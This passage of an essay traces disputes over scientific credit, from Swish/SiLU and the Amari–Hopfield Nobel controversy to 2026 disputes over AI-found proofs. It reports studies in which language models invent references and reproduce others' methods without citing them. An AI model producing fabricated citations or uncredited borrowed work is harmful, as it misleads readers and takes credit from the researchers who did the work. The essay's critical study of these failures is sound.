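where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) is an S-shaped function and β is a number that can be fixed or learned. They named it Swish. With β = 1, it turns 2 into 1.76 and −2 into −0.24, where ReLU would give 2 and 0.

Stefan Elfwing and colleagues had proposed the version with β = 1 eight months earlier, under the name SiLU, in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) discuss SiLU in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* and report that it usually did better than ReLU but worse than their own GELU. They revised the paper as late as 2023, so its current wording can't establish what they wrote in 2016.

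Readers soon pointed out the overlap. Ramachandran apologised on Reddit for not searching the literature thoroughly enough, and promised to give credit. A sentence in the version of 27 October 2017 states that Swish with β = 1 is equivalent to the function from Elfwing's group, but does not mention Hendrycks and Gimpel.

Software documentation gives the earlier papers more credit. The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, credits both with introducing the function and describes the Google group's discovery as independent. PyTorch's documentation uses the name SiLU and credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining it.

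The main things that remained new were the adjustable β and the testing. Adjusting β made little difference on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One network classified 94.7% of them correctly with β fixed at 1 and 94.5% with a learned β, compared with 93.8% for ReLU. In two other networks, the fixed and learned versions scored the same. Ramachandran and colleagues report that learning β helped some other models. Their tests on larger networks were probably more important, because they gave people a practical reason to switch. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another.

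Later papers adopted the correction unevenly. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, credits Elfwing's group with the first use of SiLU and keeps the name "swish" for the adjustable version. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) also credits them, but describes swish as the first activation function found by automated search. *TeLU Activation Function for Fast and Stable Deep Learning* (2024) credits the search with SiLU itself, and *Sparsity Hurts* (2026) still uses the name Swish for *x* · σ(*x*).

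Even the corrected Swish paper may omit an inventor of ReLU. It credits papers from 2000, 2009 and 2010, but *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) traces ReLU to Fukushima in 1969.

### Amari, Hopfield and the Nobel Prize

In October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for discoveries that enable machine learning with neural networks. In 1982, Hopfield published a network that can restore a damaged pattern from memory. Shun-ichi Amari, a Japanese engineer and mathematician, had published a very similar learning network in 1972.

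The core of both can be written in the same way. Each unit *x*ᵢ is either +1 or −1. To store a pattern *p*, the network sets the weight between units *i* and *j* to

*w*ᵢⱼ = *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ,

and adds up these products if there are several patterns. To recall a pattern, it repeatedly replaces *x*ᵢ with the sign of Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, where the sum runs over the other units.

Suppose the stored pattern is (1, 1, −1, −1) and the network starts from (1, 1, −1, 1), in which the last unit is wrong. The sum for that unit is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so the unit changes to −1 and the network matches the stored pattern.

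Hopfield changed one unit at a time, whereas Amari changed them all together. Hopfield also defined an energy,

*E* = −½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ,

with the sum over all pairs of different units, counted in both orders. In the example it falls from 0 to −6. He showed that no change of a single unit can raise the energy, so the network has to settle down eventually. Physicists knew this kind of formula from the study of magnets, and it drew many of them into research on neural networks.

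Amari therefore has a strong claim to credit for the learning network, and Hopfield for the energy argument that made it attractive to physicists. Both built on earlier work. Schmidhuber traces the network's structure, without learning, to the physicists Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising in the 1920s, and Kohonen published a similar storage rule in the same year as Amari.

In December 2024, Schmidhuber made a much harsher charge in his report *A Nobel Prize for Plagiarism*, accusing Hopfield of republishing Amari's network without credit. Hopfield's 1982 paper doesn't cite Amari's 1972 paper. But Schmidhuber uses "plagiarism" broadly enough to include unintentional reuse. Under ACM's narrower definition, the accusation would need evidence that Hopfield had used Amari's work.

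The Nobel committee's scientific background document credits Hopfield with the associative memory and mentions Amari only briefly, which was one of Schmidhuber's complaints. Merton's 41st chair can't fully explain why Amari missed out, because up to three people can share a Nobel Prize and the Academy chose only two in 2024. The Academy may have judged that Hopfield's version mattered more to physics, or it may have wanted to honour different work. The rules allow no appeal, and the Nobel archives stay closed for 50 years, so outsiders won't know the reason until then.

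### Schmidhuber's continuing campaign

Schmidhuber had earlier attacked the 2018 Turing Award. In 2022 he posted the third version of what he called a point-for-point critique of factual errors in ACM's justification for the prize and in the winners' lecture. He invited experts to email him corrections, which he described as "massive open online peer review". Outside comments can improve the report, but Schmidhuber decides which ones to accept, so the process lacks the independence of ordinary peer review.

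ACM doesn't appear to have answered the critique in public. It gave the award for making neural networks a critical part of computing, so evidence that others had some of the ideas earlier doesn't show that it chose the wrong people. If its justification credits a winner with someone else's invention, ACM could correct the text without withdrawing the prize. Anyone could also file a formal complaint about the lecture, since ACM published it. ACM communicates its decisions confidentially, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has tried.

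In September 2026, Schmidhuber made a similar claim about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system improves its own ability to improve. He writes that his 1987 diploma thesis contained "the first concrete RSI algorithms". One of them was based on genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by varying them and keeping the best. It used genetic programming to evolve better methods of genetic programming, and further levels could improve those methods in turn.

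Schmidhuber does credit Richard Bellman here, as well as I. J. Good, who wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, but he says that Good had no concrete algorithm. That distinction is fair, but it resembles the one LeCun makes between having the germ of an idea and making it work. If the first person to publish the general idea deserved the credit, Good would have a better claim than Schmidhuber.

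Later that month, the Tokyo company Sakana AI appointed Schmidhuber as its Chief Scientific Advisor, alongside his existing positions. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) credits his vision, going back to the 1987 thesis, with directly shaping the company's Darwin Gödel Machine and AI Scientist. This credit is better evidence of influence than similar equations would be, because it comes from the company that built the systems, but the company also had good reason to be generous to its new adviser.

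The announcement also supports his position on Amari, whom the English text calls "the true pioneer" of Hopfield networks. The Japanese text makes a weaker claim, crediting Amari with research that preceded those networks.

Sakana AI also credits Schmidhuber with pioneering world models, which predict what will happen if a system takes a given action. LeCun works on such models too, and Schmidhuber accused him of presenting old ideas as new in the 2022 paper that proposed building machines around them. LeCun doesn't seem to have published a detailed reply to the technical claims. His remarks that year about a chain of contributions dealt with how to share credit and didn't address how much of the proposal was new.

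### Why disputes stay open

People can agree on every date and equation and still disagree about who invented something, because they apply different criteria. The choice of criteria hardly mattered for Swish, since one formula was a special case of the other and the later authors admitted it. For Amari and Hopfield, more evidence about the equations probably wouldn't help much, because the disagreement is largely about how important the energy argument was.

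Even a dispute with a clear answer may stay open because nobody has the authority to settle it. Someone who wanted an official ruling on Hopfield's network couldn't get one from the Nobel committee, which hears no appeals, or from ACM, which didn't publish the paper. The journal that did publish it could print a correction, but no rule obliges it to settle who founded a line of research. The people who know a method's history best have often worked on it themselves and may benefit from a particular answer.

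Correcting a citation also brings very little reward. If 1,000 papers a year use a method and credit the wrong person, the inventor would have to persuade 100 groups of authors every year to get credit in even 10% of the papers. The authors gain almost nothing from the change, and it becomes harder to make after publication. NeurIPS, for example, allows only minor changes, and only for a short time after the conference. A correction to a popular survey or to software documentation would reach many more people, but the inventor may have no influence over either.

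Complaining can be risky, particularly for junior researchers. ICLR lets anyone with an account comment on submissions during the public discussion, but outsiders must use their names, while the authors stay anonymous until the conference announces its decisions. A student who points out a missing citation may therefore learn only later that the authors run a leading laboratory, whose members might one day review the student's papers or job application. The student can reduce the risk by making the comment visible only to reviewers and organisers. ACM also refuses anonymous complaints, and although it doesn't tell the accused who complained, they may be able to guess in a small specialty.

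Complainants are required to give their names because anonymous accusations are easy to make and hard to answer. The requirement probably also deters some valid complaints, though there seems to be no estimate of how many. Established researchers have less to lose by complaining. Schmidhuber's campaign for credit has annoyed many people, but it has also kept his early work in view, and Sakana AI now calls him the father of modern AI.

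### Does a correction take credit from anyone?

Schmidhuber argues that people who reinvent an idea must acknowledge the earlier work once they learn of it, and LeCun thinks much of the credit belongs to those who make an idea work. These views are usually compatible; Ramachandran and colleagues, for example, needed only one sentence to name Elfwing's group. The views conflict more when only a few people can be credited, as with the term "Hopfield network" or a prize.

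The best objection to Schmidhuber's rule is that tracing an idea's origins has no obvious end. An author who cites Hopfield would have to add Amari, then Lenz and Ising, and reference lists would fill up with papers that few readers need. A narrower duty would avoid most of this. Authors who present a formula or method as new, and later learn that someone had already published it, should cite the earliest source they know of, both in the online version of their paper and in any later paper about the method. They would not have to trace every idea behind it or agree with the inventor about who deserves most of the credit.

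## Who gets the credit when an AI system does the work?

The disputes over backpropagation and Hopfield's network were about what people had read and published. Language models now also affect who gets cited, because they suggest references and draft papers. Teams of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, make discoveries that people were trying to make themselves.

### Which papers do language models suggest?

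In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 favours highly cited papers. They gave the model the abstracts and introductions of 166 papers from four AI conferences, with the citations anonymised, and asked it to suggest the missing references from memory. The papers were newer than GPT-4's training data, so it couldn't have memorised their reference lists. The median citation count of its suggestions was 1,326 higher than that of the papers' actual references.

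About a third of the suggestions matched no known paper. Leaving these out could exaggerate the bias, because a model reproduces references to famous papers more reliably. But the gap was still 1,257 when the researchers compared each real suggestion only with the reference it replaced, and it persisted after they controlled for year, venue, title length and number of authors.

*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same group's test on 10,000 papers from all the sciences. About 90% of the real papers GPT-4o suggested as references were among the most-cited 10% in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the 10,000 papers' own references.

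*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that ten models also tend to suggest highly cited papers. The papers they suggested had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in the same fields. This comparison overstates the bias, because human authors also cite papers that are better known than average.

*Citing Less Critically* hid the sentences containing citations in 1,746 language papers and asked six models to fill the gaps. The models generally chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers originally cited. The gap was much smaller for citations that criticised or competed with earlier work, where two models chose papers with fewer citations than the originals.

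Models also suggest far fewer papers by the authors themselves or their direct collaborators. Among the citations that the researchers could trace through a co-author network, such papers made up 7–10% of the human citations and 0.5–1.6% of the models'. However, the researchers had not given the models the authors' names, so the models could not favour the authors' circle. GPT-4o did have the names in the test on 10,000 papers, and it still suggested fewer of the authors' own papers than they had cited. Authors who rely on a model may therefore cite fewer papers by their collaborators and more by famous researchers they have not worked with.

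### How suggestions could add to cumulative advantage

Under Price's rule, a paper attracts new citations roughly in proportion to those it already has, so its share of citations stays about the same on average. Models that favour famous papers more strongly than this would increase those papers' share.

Suppose two equally relevant papers have 900 and 100 citations. If authors follow Price's rule, another 1,000 citations will bring the totals to about 1,800 and 200. If half of the new citations instead come from models that always suggest the more famous paper, the totals will be about 1,850 and 150. Authors who follow the counts will then favour the famous paper slightly more than before, and later models will train on papers that cite it more often. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this loop.

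Models may also agree on which papers to cite when they can't tell which are famous. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the real titles and abstracts of 120 papers on one machine learning topic, with invented author names, shuffled years and no citation counts. Each task showed a random 30 of the papers, and the model could cite at most ten. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23–30% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with the 15.6% expected from random choice.

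Models from different companies agreed with one another almost as much as models from the same company did, so an author who consults several models will get much the same advice from each. Even with the best mixture of models, 55% of the extra concentration remained.

Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks and gave 18.9% of their citations to the most-cited tenth, close to the 18.7% that random choice would give for those tasks. This suggests that the models' shared preferences don't simply reflect good judgement that any expert would have. But one person did 41 of the 53 tasks, and the experts' choices may look random because they were careless.

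Alemohammad and colleagues then added papers written by the models to the pool, round after round. By the end, the 120 real papers made up about 8% of the pool and received 15.6% of the citations, so the models' preferences had not faded. The experiment doesn't test Price's rule, because the papers shown were always chosen at random and being cited didn't make a paper easier to find.

### References to papers that don't exist

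Language models also invent references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched for false references in 17,842 papers from three language conferences and their workshops. A program extracted about 740,000 references and flagged those that mentioned a language conference or arXiv but matched no title in any of several databases. The researchers checked the flagged references by hand and found at least one false reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.3%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%). The true numbers are probably higher, since the program skipped most references to other publishers.

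A false reference doesn't prove that a model wrote the paper. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may also copy errors from Google Scholar or reference software.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated references in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, about 1% of all accepted papers. Two thirds of the references were completely invented. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used an automated checker and found that roughly 5% of NeurIPS papers from that year contained at least two references that were probably false. They counted references with substantially wrong author lists as false, so some of the cited works may exist. One of their scans cost about four cents a paper, so scanning every paper NeurIPS accepted would cost roughly $200.

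NeurIPS told Fortune (2026) that some authors may have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked it to format the reference. This is less serious than citing a paper without ever looking for it, but the reference still needs correcting. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a statistics blog post, describes a debate over whether conferences should retract papers with such references or let the authors fix them. GPTZero's cofounder says ICLR has hired the company, which found the NeurIPS fabrications, to check future submissions.

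An invented reference can give a citation to somebody who didn't do the work instead of the person who did. Naddaf and Quill, in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, describe how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received a Google Scholar notification that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognise the cited publication, whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. But the direct effect on citation counts is small, because usually fewer than 1% of references are false. AI models' tendency to cite some real papers over others probably matters more.

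### Borrowed methods

A model can also reproduce someone's idea without citing it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for this in 50 machine-written research documents. Of these, 36 were proposals newly generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples from earlier research, including ten papers by Sakana AI's AI Scientist.

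The experts assumed that each document was plagiarised and searched for its source. They gave a 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 if a significant part of it combined methods from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. Their replies confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents (24%), including three by the AI Scientist. The figure rises to 18 (36%) if it includes the cases in which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors.

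None of these documents credited its source. The program that generated the proposals had compared each one with similar papers to screen out copies, but this check removed only about 1% of the proposals.

All 50 documents were machine-written, so the study can't show whether models borrow more than people do. Experts looking for copying would surely find some in human proposals too. The models tested are also well out of date now, and newer ones may borrow less or may just borrow in ways that are harder to detect.

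Still, the usual rules on plagiarism are hard to apply to this kind of borrowing, because a researcher who submits a machine-written proposal may never have seen the paper it copies. The missing citation would look like honest ignorance, like Hinton's of Linnainmaa's work in 1986, even if the model had learned the method from the uncited paper.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The most prominent dispute over an AI discovery so far concerns a $1 million prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The problem is whether solutions to the equations can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they can. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working on the problem together and had used several companies' models, including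 OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

The dates below come from Buckmaster, from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and, for November, from the mathematician Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a proof for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity |
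| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that somebody has solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and sets its agents to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster tells a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge will soon post results |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first ones started |
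| 6 September | OpenAI researchers speak to Buckmaster and tell him about the proof |
| 7 September | Buckmaster posts the Euler result and his account of the conversations |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |
| 20 November | Buckmaster and Alpöge release a Navier–Stokes proof with no outside force |

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents produced OpenAI's proof and that the company's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, confirmed that the proof was correct. The dispute is about credit and whether the agents' work was independent.

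#### Could the Codex sessions have helped?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, but he said he "did not get an answer" when he asked again about training (quoted by Live Science). He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and that he isn't accusing anyone.

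OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely.

Buckmaster was also suspicious because OpenAI's proof, like his own work with Alpöge, allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and he knew of hardly anyone else trying this. But Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach publicly over several years, and both teams relied heavily on it, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet, and the company had assigned different groups to versions of the problem with and without a force. The shared approach is therefore weak evidence that the agents had seen private drafts.

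OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour helped it. A report that experts have solved a problem is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it. The rumour was wrong, because Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't yet solved Navier–Stokes, but without it OpenAI might not have tried the problem that week.

#### Who was to share the credit?

Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI proposed that Buckmaster write up the company's Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge as an author. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, an issue of a science newsletter, quotes Buckmaster as saying that Bubeck found it "so annoying" that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck denies trying to deprive Alpöge of credit for his own work and has apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would recognise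 Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority, because it believed at first that they had also solved Navier–Stokes.

There is less disagreement about the results themselves. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force, and it doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea. Scientific American quotes Córdoba saying that he and his colleague were "a little bit in shock".

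The November proof is a stronger result, since nothing outside the fluid drives the breakdown. It also relied heavily on AI. It can't settle what happened in September, because by November Buckmaster and Alpöge could have read OpenAI's proof.

### Two similar claims

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had answered a question of Mikhail Gromov's by finding a group that isn't "sofic". Groups are the algebraic objects that mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and a group is sofic if finite objects can approximate it in a certain way. The mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun suspect that OpenAI's models learned from their ChatGPT conversations about the question. Torres reports the complaint second-hand, from a post about Thom's account, and no answer from OpenAI seems to be available.

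Anthropic faces a similar complaint in biology. On 23 September, it announced that Claude had discovered a system of enzymes with repeated DNA sequences nearby. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a doctoral student in Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had studied related enzymes since 2022 and had shared unpublished material with Claude. The overlap between their work and Claude's included the repeated sequences, but he had no evidence that Anthropic had used his material.

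Anthropic responded that it hadn't known of any research describing the same finding, according to *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese news report on such cases. The company also said that Claude's distinctive contribution was to recognise that the enzymes belonged to a larger system, and that Claude had not trained on users' conversations.

### Evidence in private logs

Scientists have long accused one another of using unpublished work. In the ACM case, a student copied ideas from a paper under review. The conference's records showed that the student had read that paper, and the conference gained nothing from the student's own. In the new disputes, the company that holds the records also claims the discovery. Only OpenAI can search its training data for Buckmaster's drafts, and only Anthropic can search its own for Mestre's.

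The complainants may have interests too, since Alpöge works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, although Buckmaster describes their collaboration as purely personal.

Publication dates can't settle whether OpenAI's new model learned from Buckmaster and Alpöge's sessions. OpenAI began training the model 13 days after the pair obtained their Euler proof, which makes this possible but doesn't prove it. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts and, later, the proof. The prompts could show whether an employee had passed on somebody's ideas, but not what the model had learned in training. An independent examiner would need access to the training data and to records of which sessions went into it. Even then, a search might miss drafts that the company had rewritten to remove personal details.

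Researchers can protect themselves by publishing sooner. Torres cites the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who observed that Lean proofs now serve as timestamps in priority disputes. A public proof shows that its authors had the result by its publication date, though it doesn't show whether a rival reached it independently.

Other researchers have become more secretive. Zhang describes a biologist in Münster who lets AI tools check her code only after she has replaced variable names with generic labels, and a laboratory head in Auckland who forbids students to upload protected information to commercial models. The economist Baker (2026), in *AI Didn’t Steal the Mathematician’s Work, Sam Altman Did*, fears that researchers will stop sharing unfinished work at open seminars. Merton saw the same pressure towards secrecy among human rivals.

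Keeping work secret may not protect a scientist's priority much. The chief scientist of Resolution, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, told reporters that agents could keep beating scientists to results using only published knowledge. A scientist could then lose priority even if nobody had taken their work, and would not be able to tell this from a leak.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies in a declaration that September. According to Torres, they called the companies' focus on benchmark problems "severely misaligned" with the goals of mathematics and said that rushed announcements raise "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". Zhang reports that *Nature* urged companies in a 16 September editorial to work with scientists on a reliable and transparent way to assign credit. It also called for independent verification,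 more openness about how the research was done, and proper acknowledgement of earlier work. Companies could adopt these proposals voluntarily, but neither the medallists nor *Nature* can require them to open their logs.

### Can an AI system be an author?

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that AI agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. The scientists who use the agents must therefore supervise them, disclose what they did, and answer questions about the research. Baker similarly holds that OpenAI would be to blame if its system did take somebody's work, since the system acts only because a person or company starts it.

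Responsibility and credit are separate, because a person can be responsible for a proof without having thought of any of its ideas. If an agent finds the main argument and its supervisor appears as the only author, readers who don't know about the agent will give the supervisor too much credit. Specific disclosure can correct this. "We used AI tools" could describe anything from correcting spelling to finding the whole proof. A useful statement would specify who chose the problem, which ideas came from earlier papers, what the agents found and how people checked it.

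Agents found the proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, but the company disclosed that its researchers chose the problems, wrote the prompts, moved agents to Navier–Stokes once the Euler result looked promising, and used Codex to pass useful findings between groups. Few universities could pay for such an effort, so if credit goes to whoever runs the agents, companies will get more of it. Their papers already receive a disproportionate share of citations.
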